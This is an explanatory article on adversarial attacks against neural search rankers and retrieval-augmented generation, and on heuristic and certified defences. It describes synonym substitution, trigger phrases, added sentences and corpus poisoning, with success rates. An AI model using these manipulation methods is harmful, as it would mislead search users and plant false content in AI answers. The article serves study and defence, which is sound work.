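# Heuristic and certified defences against adversarial attacks on neural ranking models

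## How search rankings are attacked and how a defence is judged

A neural ranking model is a neural network that scores how relevant a document is to a search query, so that a search engine can sort documents by score. Web search and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) both use such models. In RAG, a language model answers a question from documents that a search component has retrieved. Neural rankers order results better than older formulas that count matching words, but small changes to a page's text can move it far up the list. Deliberately changing a page to raise its rank in this way is an adversarial attack. Sellers, advertisers and propagandists have a motive to do this, and many already pay for search engine optimisation, some of which breaks the search engines' rules.

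Defences are either heuristic or certified. A heuristic defence, which many papers call empirical, is supported by its results against tested attacks. Examples include retraining the ranker on attacked documents and filtering out suspicious documents. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack in a stated set can succeed on a given input.

### Two-stage search

Running a large neural network over every document for every query would take too long. MS MARCO, the collection of web texts and real Bing queries used in most experiments in this field, has about 8.8 million passages in its passage version alone. Search systems therefore work in two stages. The first stage quickly fetches a short list of candidates, typically 100 or 1,000. It may use BM25, a formula that scores documents higher when the query's words occur in them often, gives rare words more weight and corrects for document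 length. It may instead use a dense retriever, a model that turns queries and documents into vectors and fetches the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. In the second stage, called re-ranking, a slower and more accurate model reorders the candidates.

In most of the experiments, the re-ranker is BERT, a Google language model, with extra training on search data. *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement. The system joins the query and one document into a single text, with a marker between them. BERT turns this text into a vector, which a final step converts into a relevance score between 0 and 1. The system repeats this for each candidate and sorts the candidates by score.

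Suppose somebody searches for "how long does passport renewal take" and the first stage has fetched five pages. The scores here are invented.

| Page | Score | Rank | Rank after a weak edit to E | Rank after a strong edit to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: passport office, current waiting times | 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: news report on renewal delays | 0.81 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C: travel forum thread on renewals | 0.70 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
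| D: guide to passport photos | 0.52 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| E: advertisement for a courier firm | 0.31 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The owner of page E wants more visitors and changes some of its words. A weak edit raises E's score from 0.31 to 0.58, just enough to pass D. A stronger one raises it to 0.86 and moves E into second place. Pages B, C and D keep their old scores, because the ranker scores each page separately, but all three drop a place. If the search engine shows only three results, the forum thread no longer appears and an advertisement is near the top.

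### The main kinds of attack

The attack figures below date from 2022 to 2024. They show what was possible against the rankers researchers tested in those years, mostly BERT and related models, and do not measure how vulnerable a search engine is today.

Keyword stuffing, the oldest method, packs the query's words into the page. It still works on neural rankers. In *PRADA*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) overwrote a run of words in each target with query terms, and 93.1% of the documents and 99.5% of the shorter passages rose in the rankings. But stuffing is easy to detect. At the most lenient setting they tried, a spam detector flagged 81.0% of the stuffed documents.

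Synonym substitution is harder to notice than stuffing. The PRADA attack first trains a copy of the target ranker and uses it to find the words that matter most to a document's score. It then tries synonyms for those words one at a time and keeps a replacement only if the document's rank in the target ranker improves. The attack raised the rank of 96.7% of documents while changing 4.0% of their words, and of 91.4% of passages while changing 7.8%. The same spam detector, at the same setting, flagged only 7.1% of the altered documents. Human judges thought 85% of them were unaltered, compared with 88% of the originals and 6% of stuffed documents.

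Other attackers leave the original words alone and insert a short trigger phrase. The idea goes back to *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020), which introduced texts that are unrelated to a query but that a model judges similar to it. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Order-Disorder*, built on this with an attack called PAT. It composes a phrase of about six words, choosing each word to raise the score while a language model keeps the phrase fluent and a further check keeps it compatible with the passage. In one example, the query is about a type of volcanic eruption and the passage is about the French and Indian War. Adding "is known as torvolf" to the front of the passage moved it from rank 998 to rank 65. A similar phrase composed without the fluency requirement moved it to rank 6, so the requirement weakened the attack here.

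Corpus poisoning adds whole documents to the collection and targets the first stage of retrieval. Editing a page to raise its re-ranking score has no effect if the first stage never fetches that page, so a poisoner writes text whose vector lies close to the vectors of chosen queries. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey of the field by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), describes a version that repeatedly adjusts a document's words to bring it as close as possible to a whole set of queries, so that a few documents contaminate many searches. In a RAG system, the planted text can then go straight to the language model that writes the answer.

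New attacks continue to appear. *Led to Mislead* (2026) injects adversarial content to mislead neural rankers, and *SentAttack* (2026) attacks dense retrievers at the sentence level.

### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has access to the model, including its parameters, and can calculate directly which words would change a score most. In *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022) show that three well-chosen words at the start of short, irrelevant passages were enough, on average, to lift them from below rank 50 into the top three.

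A black-box attacker can only send queries and see the results. Some systems return relevance scores, while others return only an ordered list, as public search engines normally do and as PRADA assumes. A grey-box attacker has some of the information available to a white-box attacker.

Secrecy protects a ranker less than one might expect, because each ordered list shows which documents the ranker scores above others. With enough lists, an attacker can train an imitation of the ranker and run a white-box attack on the imitation. One imitation that Liu and colleagues trained for PAT shared 77% of its top ten results with the original. Some attacks need no imitation. *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) generates sentences close in meaning to both the query and the original page and inserts them into the page. Almost 96% of the documents it attacked at ranks 51 to 100 reached the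 top ten.

### Heuristic and certified defences

Once a heuristic defence is published, attackers can design attacks to get around it. Researchers call these adaptive attacks, and a defence that works against older attacks may still fail against them. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (2023), which proposes a way to retrain rankers on attacked documents, leaves defence against "other or unseen attacks" to future work.

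Certification is meant to end this race between attackers and defenders. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea from text classification to search. Almost any edit shifts a document's score a little, so a ranker cannot realistically guarantee that no document will ever move. The paper instead chose to protect the top K places, where K is a number such as 3 or 10.

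The definition needs two ingredients. One is the ranked list for a query q. The other is the perturbation set S(d), which contains all the altered documents that the attacker is allowed to produce from a document d. The ranker has certified top-K robustness on that list if there is a proof that

Rank(q, d′) > K, for every document d below position K and every d′ in S(d).

In the passport example with K = 3, pages D and E are the possible attackers. Page C is in the last protected place with a score of 0.70, so the list is robust if no allowed version of D or E reaches that score. The strong edit to E scored 0.86, so if S(E) contains that edit, the list cannot have a valid certificate. If S(E) contains only edits as weak as the first one, and the same holds for D, a certificate is possible.

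A defence cannot check every version one by one, because an average MS MARCO passage has 58 words, and four synonyms for each word give 5⁵⁸ versions, or about 3.5 × 10⁴⁰. A certified defence must instead calculate an upper limit on the score that any version can reach. The methods for altered words do this by randomised smoothing, which averages the scores of many randomly altered copies.

The guarantee covers only whether a document outside the top K can enter it. When K is 10, a document can still climb from rank 90 to rank 11. An edit can also move a document already in the top K from third place to first, and the guarantee does not ensure that the top K results are good. If the ranker scores each document separately, and no single document outside the top K can be edited to reach the score of the document at position K, the guarantee also holds when many outside documents are edited at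 the same time.

The attacks this definition covers depend on S(d). Wu and colleagues let the attacker swap words for listed synonyms. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the definition but lets the attacker replace a limited number of words with any others. Neither set includes documents that someone adds to the collection.

The top K matters because users rarely look further. Wu and colleagues cite a marketing website which reports that 36.4% of users click the first search result, 12.5% the second and 2.2% the tenth. The exact percentages deserve little trust, but the steep fall is well known. The cut-off is sharper in RAG because the language model receives only the documents that the system passes on.

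### The measures

The usual measure of ranking quality is MRR@10, the mean reciprocal rank. Each query scores one divided by the rank of its first relevant result, or zero if the top ten contain none, and MRR@10 is the average over all queries. If the first relevant results for three queries are at ranks 1, 4 and 15, the MRR@10 is (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or about 0.42. Many papers multiply it by 100. On that scale, Liu and colleagues list 18.7 for BM25 and 35.2 for a BERT re-ranker on MS MARCO passages. This gap explains why search companies accept the risks of neural ranking.

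Evaluating a defence requires measuring MRR@10 twice. The score on clean lists, before any attack, shows how much the defence reduces ranking quality for ordinary users, and the score on attacked lists shows how much quality remains after manipulation. However, MRR@10 doesn't reflect changes below the first relevant page. In the passport example, the relevant page A stays first even after the strong edit, so the reciprocal rank is 1 before and after, although an advertisement is now second.

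Papers define attack success rate in two ways. Some use it for the share of attacked documents that rise by at least one place, and others for the share that enter the top K. The weak edit to page E succeeds only under the first definition.

The PAT experiments by Liu and colleagues, which reported both measures, show how much the choice between them matters. The researchers took the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 passages for each query and attacked MiniLM, a compact relative of BERT. Of these passages, 92.2% rose, but only 4.6% reached the top 20. When the trigger phrases were built on an imitation of a different ranker, 92.8% rose, but only 0.6% reached the top 20.

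| Attack | Source | Starting ranks | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, documents | Wu and colleagues | 11–100 | any rise | 96.7% |
| PAT on MiniLM | Liu and colleagues | last 5 of 1,000 | any rise | 92.2% |
| PAT on MiniLM | Liu and colleagues | last 5 of 1,000 | entry into top 20 | 4.6% |
| EMPRA | Bigdeli and colleagues | 51–100 | entry into top 10 | almost 96% |
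| EMPRA | Bigdeli and colleagues | 996–1,000 | entry into top 10 | 65% |

PRADA and EMPRA both have figures of about 96%, but these measure very different achievements, so comparing or averaging them would be misleading. The starting rank also matters, as the two EMPRA rows show. Two results tables in *RobustMask* are mislabelled "defense success rate" but report attack success rates, so a lower figure there means a better defence.

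The main measure for certified defences is the certified robust query rate (CRQ), the share of test queries whose ranked list has certified top-K robustness. If the proof succeeds for 20 of 200 queries, the CRQ is 10%. Measuring CRQ does not involve running an attack. A query without a certificate may still be safe in practice, because the upper limit in the proof can be too conservative.

Wu and colleagues connect certification to actual attacks with a conditional success rate. They attack the lists that have a certificate and count how many of the attacked documents rise. The rate can be above zero even when every proof is correct, because the certificate rules out only rises into the top K.

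CRQ figures are comparable only if K and the perturbation set are the same. Liu and colleagues compare their top-10 CRQ of 58% with 9.5% for the earlier method of Wu and colleagues. The earlier certificate covers an attacker who may replace every word in a document, but only with listed synonyms. The newer one covers an attacker who may replace a limited number of words with any others. Neither perturbation set contains the other, so the gap does not establish which ranker is harder to attack.

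## What heuristic and certified defences assume about the attacker

Every certificate depends on its perturbation set S(d), and researchers disagree about how reasonable the usual sets are. *RobustMask* criticises earlier certified methods for assuming "overly strong adversarial knowledge". This phrase combines two separate issues, how much the attacker knows about the ranker and how much the defender knows about the attacker's possible moves. Certified defences allow for an attacker who knows everything about the ranker, which only strengthens their guarantees. Their demanding assumption is that the attacker will stay within a set the defender has specified in advance.

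### What the attacker knows about the ranker

A certificate covers every document in S(d), no matter how the attacker finds it. Access to the ranker's parameters makes it easier to find a high-scoring document in S(d), but does not add any documents to the set.

In the passport example, page C holds the last protected place with a score of 0.70. Suppose S(E) contains every version of the courier advertisement that a list of synonyms allows, and the best of them scores 0.64. An attacker who sees only ranked lists might settle for a version that scores 0.58, while one with a copy of the ranker might find the 0.64 version. Both versions score below page C, so the same certificate covers both attackers.

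Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Text-CRS* that a certified text classifier's guarantee holds against both white-box and black-box attackers, whatever method they use, as long as the changes stay within the certified limit. Smoothing methods estimate an average from a sample, so their guarantees carry a small statistical uncertainty. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 random copies of a document and accepted a certificate only at a confidence of at least 95%.

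Assuming a fully informed attacker is a precaution, because the guarantee still holds if real attackers know less. A mistake about S(d) is more serious, because the guarantee does not cover attacks outside that set.

The attacker's knowledge matters much more for a heuristic defence than for a certified one, because the measured success rate depends on how well the attacker searched. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) added a single word to documents that BM25 had retrieved for 43 test queries. They chose the word closest in meaning to the whole query. Placing it at the start of the document, which requires no access to the ranker, raised the rank of 56.6% of the documents under a BERT ranker. When the attacker used the ranker's parameters to choose the position, the figure was 91.0%. A defence tested only against an attacker without access to the ranker could therefore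 look much more effective than it is.

Part of that gap comes from effort, however, because the informed attacker tried 20 promising positions and kept the best. Anyone who can see relevance scores could do much the same by trial and error. The gap was also narrower on monoT5, a ranker built on Google's T5 language model, where the two figures were 57.5% and 65.2%. *SentAttack*, which targets dense retrievers, reports a similarly small difference. The attack brought 35.2% of its target documents into the top ten when it used an imitation of the retriever, and 38.8% when it used the retriever itself. A defence designed for a white-box attacker therefore needs to be only a little stronger than one designed for a competent black-box attacker.

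### What the defender knows about the attacker

In the body of *RobustMask*, Liu and colleagues specify the assumption they criticise in the abstract. They say the earlier method requires the defender to know the attacker's substitution strategy and lexicon, which they call unrealistic. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, had already made the same complaint about certified defences for text classifiers, writing that these assume defenders "have been informed of how the adversaries generate synonyms".

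The method of Wu and colleagues fits this description. The defence needs a list of the synonyms that the attacker may use and a separate table from which it draws random replacements for smoothing. Wu and colleagues built this table from the attack's synonym set by keeping each word's nearest neighbours. Their experiments therefore show how the defence performs when defender and attacker work from the same synonym set.

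The complaint is slightly too strong, though, because the proof only requires the defender's list to contain every replacement the attacker will use, not to match the attacker's list exactly. If the defender lists "quick", "rapid" and "speedy" as synonyms of "fast", the proof covers an attacker who uses only "quick" and "rapid", but a single unlisted word, such as "express", takes a document out of the set the proof covers.

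Attackers have good reason to use words outside the defender's synonym list. In one test, *SentAttack* varied the minimum similarity between a replacement and the original word. Lowering the minimum from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the share of target passages that reached the top 1,000 from 38.4% to 64.7%. A defender who certifies only the closest synonyms would leave out the replacements that made the attack much stronger. The main drawback of these replacements for the attacker is less fluent text.

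Liu and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues do not restrict the attacker to a list of substitutes. Their certificates, which both rely on randomly masking words, let the attacker replace a word with any other, including a misspelling or a word from the query. Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the texts in a collection of news items against any change to five words, and more than half of those in a second dataset, SST2, against any change to two words.

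This is an improvement, but the defender still has to define a set. The set now contains every text that has the same length as the original and differs from it in at most R word positions. This number of differing positions is called the Hamming distance.

A defence that covers a larger set of texts does not necessarily give more protection. With four listed synonyms per word, an average 58-word passage has more than 10⁴⁰ versions. Replacing up to three of its words with any others from a vocabulary of 30,000 allows only about 8 × 10¹⁷, but it lets the attacker insert up to three of the query's own words, which may raise the passage's rank more than any number of synonyms.

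### What heuristic defences assume

Heuristic defences also rely on an assumption about the attacker, namely that future attacks will resemble those the defence was fitted to, although papers seldom state it. A ranker retrained on attacked documents learns from the attacks its developers chose. A filter detects traits that earlier manipulated pages shared. Wu and colleagues note that in the usual form of adversarial training, too, the developer knows the set of perturbations at training time, so the criticism that a defence assumes too much knowledge of the attacker applies to both heuristic and certified defences.

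Evidence suggests that heuristic defences work better against attacks that resemble the ones they were designed for. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier studies of text models in which adversarial training worked well against the attack used in training but less well against unseen ones. In search, the spam detector in the PRADA experiments similarly caught most keyword-stuffed documents but few of those altered with synonyms.

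A heuristic defence has no formal limit on the attacks it covers, so it may stop one that nobody thought to list, but no one can say beforehand which attacks it will stop. With a certified defence, an engineer can check whether a new attack belongs to the written set that the guarantee covers. If it doesn't, the certified ranker may still resist the attack in practice, but only a test can show this, as with any heuristic defence.

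### Which set contains which attack

The table compares four perturbation sets. The first two are those of Wu and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues. The third allows up to r edits, each inserting, deleting or replacing one word. Huang and colleagues certify text classifiers against this set. In the fourth, the attacker does not change existing documents but adds new ones with any content.

| Attack | Listed synonyms | Any R words replaced | Up to r words inserted, deleted or replaced | Whole new documents |
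|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution (PRADA) | If every synonym is listed | If at most R words change | If at most r words change | No |
| Keyword stuffing that overwrites words | No | If at most R words change | If at most r words change | No |
| One word replaced by a query-related word | Only if the pair is listed | Yes | Yes | No |
| One query-related word inserted | No | No | Yes | No |
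| Short trigger phrase added (PAT) | No | No | If the phrase has at most r words | No |
| Sentence added (EMPRA, *Led to Mislead*) | No | No | If the sentence has at most r words | No |
| Text from other documents added, then synonyms swapped (*SentAttack*) | No | No | If r covers all the changes | If posted as a new document |
| Corpus poisoning | No | No | No | Yes, up to the number allowed |

The row for one inserted word shows how narrow a substitution set can be. Huang and colleagues point out that a single insertion voids every certificate that covers only substitutions. An insertion can void the certificate without defeating the ranker. The best one-word attack by Karmakar and colleagues raised documents by about 13 places on average under the BERT ranker, and most such rises would end well outside the top ten, though the certificate does not guarantee this.

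Cutting a document back to its original length after an insertion does not bring it into the set. Suppose the attacker adds "renewal" to the front of the five-word text "Our couriers deliver passports overnight" and the system drops the last word, leaving "Renewal our couriers deliver passports". Every position now holds a different word, so the Hamming distance is five, even though the text changed by only two edits, one insertion and one deletion.

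*RobustMask* tests some attacks that its certificate for a small R does not cover. For attacks that add a trigger phrase, Liu and colleagues placed the phrase at the start of each document and removed the same length of text from the end, to turn the attack into word replacement. They limited the added content to 5% of the document, or about three words in an average passage. However, the added phrase shifts the remaining text, which changes the word at nearly every position. The evidence that the ranker resists these attacks is therefore only experimental.

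An attacker can also combine changes to words, phrases and sentences, as Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2024) do in *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*. They use a learning system to decide which types of change to make and where, and their attack succeeded more often than attacks limited to one type. Some of the altered documents may fall inside a substitution set, but the attacker has no reason to keep them there.

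### The 2026 attacks that add text

Two attacks published in 2026 lie outside both sets for which researchers have certified rankers. In *Led to Mislead*, the attacker trains a language model to write a sentence that fits a page and raises its rank for a chosen query, leaving the page's original text unchanged. The attacker can edit the page before the search engine indexes it, but sees only the order of the results while preparing the attack.

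To train the model, the researchers built a collection of successful examples, keeping the best sentence they found for each page. In that collection, 62.2% of the pages that started at ranks 51 to 100 reached the top ten, as did 29.1% of those that started in the bottom five of 1,000. Because the examples were selected for success, these figures don't measure the finished system's success rate. They do show that adding a single sentence can move a page much further than a reader might expect if they assumed that a certificate for substitutions also covered added sentences.

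*SentAttack* targets the first stage of search. It adds text from documents relevant to the query and then replaces some words with synonyms. Among long documents that started outside the top 1,000, the full attack moved 34.9% into the top ten, compared with 4.5% for added text alone and 15.6% for synonyms alone. The full attack's success rate is higher than the other two rates added together. This matters for certification because separate proofs against synonyms and added text would not cover an attacker who uses both.

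Another reason existing ranking certificates don't cover the attack is that Wu et al. and Liu et al. certify a list of candidates that the first stage has already retrieved. A page that enters the list because of the attack was not there when the defender checked the clean list, so the certificate does not cover it.

A neural re-ranker undid much of the damage in the experiments. After it reordered lists of 100 documents, 4.9% of the attacked documents that had started outside the top 1,000 were in the top ten, compared with 13.5% of those that had started at ranks 101 to 200. The attack was not designed to fool the re-ranker, so an attacker who targets both stages may get more documents into the top ten.

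### Why a larger set is harder to certify

The defender is free to specify a larger set of attacks, but for a fixed ranker, adding attacks to the set can only reduce what the defender can prove. *RS-Del* (2023), the source of the *Randomized Deletion* technique behind the certificates of Huang and colleagues, lets the defender specify whether the attacker may make insertions, deletions, substitutions or any combination of these.

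To see why, let M(S) be the highest score that any document outside the top K can reach through changes in S. A certificate requires M(S) to be lower than the score of the document at position K. If a larger set S′ contains everything in S, then

M(S) ≤ M(S′),

because the best version in S is still available in S′. Every list that is robust for the larger set is therefore robust for the smaller one, but not the other way round.

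In the passport example, suppose that listed synonyms can raise page D's score to at most 0.66 and page E's to at most 0.64. Both are below page C's 0.70, so a certificate is possible. Now suppose the attacker can also insert one word, and that this raises page D's highest possible score to 0.73. The list is no longer robust, although the ranker and its clean results have not changed.

A larger set of permitted changes can also prevent the defender from certifying lists that are safe, because the upper limit that the proof uses in place of M(S) usually rises as the set grows. Better mathematics alone will not always solve this, since Wu and colleagues prove that their limit is the lowest possible unless the defender knows more about the ranker than its average score on the randomly altered copies.

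In text classification, Huang and colleagues measured how many word insertions, deletions and replacements they could certify for each text. The median was two for both news items averaging 38 words and film reviews averaging 231, six for emails in a spam-detection dataset, and eight for news articles averaging 385 words. Even eight edits would not cover many added sentences, and a ranker might not do as well, since a ranking certificate must also separate documents with similar scores.

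A defence can also list an operation without usefully covering it. Zhang and colleagues present certificates for substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion, each with its own mathematical measure of change. Huang and colleagues converted the certificates into numbers of edited words and found that the certified number was zero for any text longer than two words.

The defender can regain some protection by changing the model. Huang and colleagues trained their classifiers on texts from which they had randomly deleted 80% to 95% of the words, so that no small group of words could decide the result. This reduced accuracy on ordinary texts by between 0.2 percentage points on the emails and 5.2 on the film reviews.

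No training can make top-K certification work against an attacker who can add whole new documents. If the attacker may write anything, they can add an exact copy of page A, the passport office's own page. A ranker that judges pages by their text must give the copy the same score, 0.92, which places it above page C. The ranker could prevent this only by refusing to place good new pages near the top, which would make it useless for search. Certificates against corpus poisoning therefore have to guarantee something else, such as a limit on how far a given number of planted documents can change the final answer.

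## Training rankers on attacked documents

The most direct heuristic defence is to add manipulated documents to the ranker's training data, so that it learns to score them as it would score the originals. In the passport example, the training data would include several reworded versions of the courier advertisement, and training would push each version's score back below those of the useful pages. The trained ranker runs as fast as before, because only its parameters have changed. The methods differ in where the manipulated documents come from and in what the ranker has to learn from them.

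### Random synonyms

Data augmentation adds altered documents to the training set without running an attack. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* includes a simple version as a baseline. It makes two extra copies of every document by replacing randomly chosen words with synonyms, changing as many words as the attacker would. The ranker then trains on the enlarged collection with an ordinary hinge loss, which penalises it whenever a relevant document does not outscore an irrelevant one by a set margin. Because the synonyms don't change a document's relevance, the ranker learns to rely less on exact wording.

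The weakness is that random copies rarely resemble those made by an attacker who chooses each synonym for its effect on the score. Training on two random versions exposes the ranker to typical rewordings but not extreme ones.

### Generated attacks

Adversarial training uses documents that an attack has produced. In its ideal form, it adjusts the ranker to make the average of

max loss(q, d′), over all d′ in S(d),

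as small as possible across the training queries and documents. For each document, an inner step looks for the permitted version that the ranker handles worst. An outer step then changes the parameters so that the ranker handles that version better.

Searching all of S(d) is infeasible, so in practice training uses the best version that one attack finds in place of the maximum. The PIAT paper applies the PRADA synonym attack to ten irrelevant candidates for each of 100,000 training queries, with at most 20 replacements per document. This produces about a million attacked documents, and the paper lists the time required as a limitation.

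Early work on image search showed that methods from classification do not always transfer to ranking. In *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020), Zhou, Niu and colleagues applied the leading defence for image classifiers, but the training loss diverged, possibly because the attacks were too strong. They then trained on images altered to move their vectors as far as possible from the starting point, in any direction. Every ranking attack they studied had to move a vector a long way, so a ranker that resists such movement should resist all of them. Training converged, but robustness improved only moderately.

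### Perturbation-invariant adversarial training

Training on attacked documents often makes a ranker worse on clean ones. Perturbation-invariant adversarial training (PIAT) aims to avoid this, and its design is based on splitting the ranker's errors into parts. Let π(d) be the position the ranker gives document d and y(d) the correct position. The attacker may replace up to a fixed share of a document's words with synonyms.

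The natural ranking error, R_nat, is the share of documents for which π(d) ≠ y(d) before any attack. The boundary ranking error, R_bdy, is the share of documents that the ranker places correctly but that some permitted edit can lift to a higher position. The robust ranking error is their sum:

R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy.

Suppose the original order of the five passport pages is correct and permitted edits can raise only pages D and E in the ranking. Then R_nat is 0, and R_bdy and R_rob are both 0.4.

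Training cannot reduce R_bdy directly, because that would require the correct position of every document, and search datasets label only a few documents per query. The paper's main theorem removes y(d) from the problem:

R_bdy ≤ the share of documents for which some permitted d′ has π(d′) ≠ π(d).

Any document counted on the left-hand side has an edit that moves it, so it also counts on the right. The right-hand side depends only on whether the ranker's output stays the same after an edit, so training can use unlabelled documents.

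The paper also argues that the bound is tight, with a gap no larger than R_nat. This argument wrongly assumes that every change of position is a move up, but an edit can also lower a document. Suppose the ranker orders the five pages perfectly and the only edits that change anything push page B down. R_nat and R_bdy are then both 0, but the right-hand side is 1/5. The theorem still holds, and counting only upward moves on the right would repair the claim about the gap. Even then the claim would be weak, because R_nat counts every document that is not in exactly the right place, which in a list of 100 is likely to be most of them.

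The theorem is not a certificate either. Calculating the right-hand side would mean checking every permitted edit. Its use is as a guide to the training loss, which is

L = λ L_nat + (1 − λ) L_adv.

L_nat compares the ranker's output with the labels and is small when relevant documents score well above irrelevant ones. L_adv compares the ranker's output on a clean list with its output on the same list after an attack on some of the documents. The weight λ was 0.5 in the main experiments. In tests with λ from 0.2 to 0.8, high values made the ranker considerably easier to attack and only marginally improved its results on clean lists, while low values had the opposite effects.

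The researchers tried three ways to calculate L_adv:

- **KL divergence** turns the scores in each list into shares that add up to one and measures how far the two sets of shares differ. This is a mild penalty. With the invented passport scores, the strong edit that lifts page E from fifth place to second produces a divergence of only 0.02, because the other four pages keep their scores.
- **ListNet** compares the probabilities that the two sets of scores give to whole orderings of the list. This takes positions into account, but even five pages have 120 possible orderings, so the full calculation quickly becomes too large.
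- **ListMLE** considers a single ordering, the one from the clean list, and penalises the ranker if the attacked scores make it unlikely. In the passport example, the strong edit halves the probability of the original order, from 1.7% to 0.9%.

### Results against the attack used in training

The test used MS MARCO passages and 1,000 queries. BM25 fetched 100 candidates per query, and the ranker under test sorted them. The researchers then attacked nine passages in each list, one from each block of ten positions between 11 and 100. An attack succeeded if it raised the passage's rank at all. The table gives the results for BERT and includes CertDR, the certified method of Wu and colleagues, which averages a passage's scores over copies in which random synonyms replace some words.

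| Defence | MRR@10, clean | MRR@10, attacked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 0.3831 | 0.3225 | 92.1% |
| Random synonyms | 0.3705 | 0.3315 | 63.2% |
| Adversarial training | 0.3743 | 0.3451 | 55.1% |
| PIAT, KL divergence | 0.3860 | 0.3686 | 41.2% |
| PIAT, ListNet | 0.3892 | 0.3728 | 36.1% |
| PIAT, ListMLE | 0.3910 | 0.3705 | 38.3% |
| CertDR | 0.3202 | 0.3026 | 56.9%, certified queries only |

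Under attack, the standard ranker lost about 16% of its MRR@10, compared with 8% for the adversarially trained ranker and 4% for the one trained using PIAT with ListNet. Two other neural rankers showed the same pattern. PIAT with ListNet cut the attack success rate from 95.1% to 48.3% on ConvKNRM, an older and smaller network, and from 90.3% to 35.0% on PROP, a model pre-trained for search.

Training on documents with random synonym substitutions achieved almost four-fifths of the reduction in attack success that adversarial training did, without requiring any attacks to be run. Much of the benefit of adversarial training may therefore come from training on any reworded documents, and less from training on especially harmful ones.

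PIAT also ranked clean lists slightly better than standard training did. The researchers attribute this to the extra unlabelled documents, so the comparison partly reflects a difference in the amount of training material. Among the three versions on BERT, only ListMLE showed a statistically significant improvement in clean MRR@10 over the best alternative.

CertDR's attack success rate is conditional, so it cannot be compared directly with the other figures. On the clean scores, which are comparable, CertDR lost far more ranking quality than any of the trained defences.

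The paper does not report how many attacked passages entered the top ten. It also does not make clear whether the researchers ran the attack afresh against each defended ranker. If they reused documents written to fool the standard BERT ranker, the test was easier for the defended rankers.

Later work applied similar training to dense retrievers. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports that it improved resistance to the synonym attack at every model size and every amount of training data. The gains were also predictable. On MS MARCO, the error on attacked lists closely followed

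error = (2,810 / n)^0.80 + 0.07,

where n is the number of labelled training pairs. Doubling the data therefore removes about 43% of the error above the floor of 0.07. No such curve fitted the retrievers that had not trained on attacks, because their results fluctuated too much.

In the same experiments, adversarial training gave the best robustness of the four training strategies compared but ranked clean documents poorly, which suggests a trade-off between the two goals. The proposed remedy, Pareto training, adjusts the weight between the two losses throughout training, whereas PIAT fixes that weight, λ, in advance.

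A larger model is not a reliable substitute for such training. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, inserted a random sentence at the start of highly relevant passages. The altered passage reached the top five in 34.2% of cases with the smaller version of BGE, a widely used dense retriever, and in 56.3% with the larger one. The larger version of the re-ranker monoT5 was more resistant than the smaller one, with a rate of 42.1% compared with 57.3%.

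Corpus poisoning appears harder to counter through training. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which SimLM, another dense retriever, was trained further with 7,000 poisoned documents as examples of irrelevant text. The share of attacks that reached first place fell by an average of 7.9% in relative terms, so a success rate of 50% would become about 46%. The test used the same attack that had produced the training examples.

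### Why the protection can fail to carry over

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the documents that one search procedure finds, which need not include the worst document in the set. If A(d) is the version that attack A finds, then

loss(q, A(d)) ≤ max loss(q, d′), over all d′ in S(d).

Good results on the left-hand side put no limit on the right.

Suppose PRADA finds a version of the courier advertisement that scores 0.86, and retraining lowers its score to 0.35. Another version that scores 0.80 might need two replacements that raise the score only when made together. PRADA would miss this version because it tests replacements one at a time and would drop the first before trying the second. Retraining might also lower the second version's score if what the ranker learns about wording generalises, but the method does not ensure this.

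The problem grows when the new attack uses a different kind of edit. One common form of training changes each word's embedding, the numbers that represent it, and leaves the text unchanged. It uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the embeddings in the direction that most increases the ranker's error, while keeping them close to their starting values. A synonym's embedding is usually close to the original word's, so this training might help against synonym attacks. But adding a phrase to the front of a document shifts all the later words, so almost every position holds a quite different word, and the embeddings there change by far more than the training allowed.

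### Transfer between attacks

The *RobustMask* experiments allow a partial test of this explanation. Liu and colleagues trained one BERT ranker with PGD and another on documents produced by PAT, the attack that adds a short trigger phrase. They then ran four attacks on queries from TREC DL 2019, a small test collection with detailed relevance judgements. The table shows the percentage of attacks that moved a document into the top ten and, after the slash, the top 20. These are attack success rates, although the captions on the original tables describe them differently.

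| Attack | Standard BERT | Trained with PGD | Trained on PAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword stuffing | 92.9 / 95.2 | 73.8 / 88.1 | 57.1 / 71.4 |
| Semantic collision | 51.2 / 70.7 | 75.6 / 68.3 | 43.9 / 51.2 |
| PAT | 29.3 / 24.4 | 31.7 / 22.0 | 26.8 / 17.7 |
| PRADA | 78.6 / 85.7 | 38.1 / 64.3 | 31.0 / 50.0 |

In the top-ten results, PGD training halved PRADA's success rate but raised that of semantic collisions, which add text that the model wrongly scores as similar to the query. That fits the explanation, but the percentages imply only 41 or 42 attacked queries, so a single query accounts for 2.4 points. Collisions succeeded on about 21 queries before PGD training and 31 after it. That is a large difference for a test of this size, but in the top-20 results, collisions succeeded on one fewer query after PGD training.

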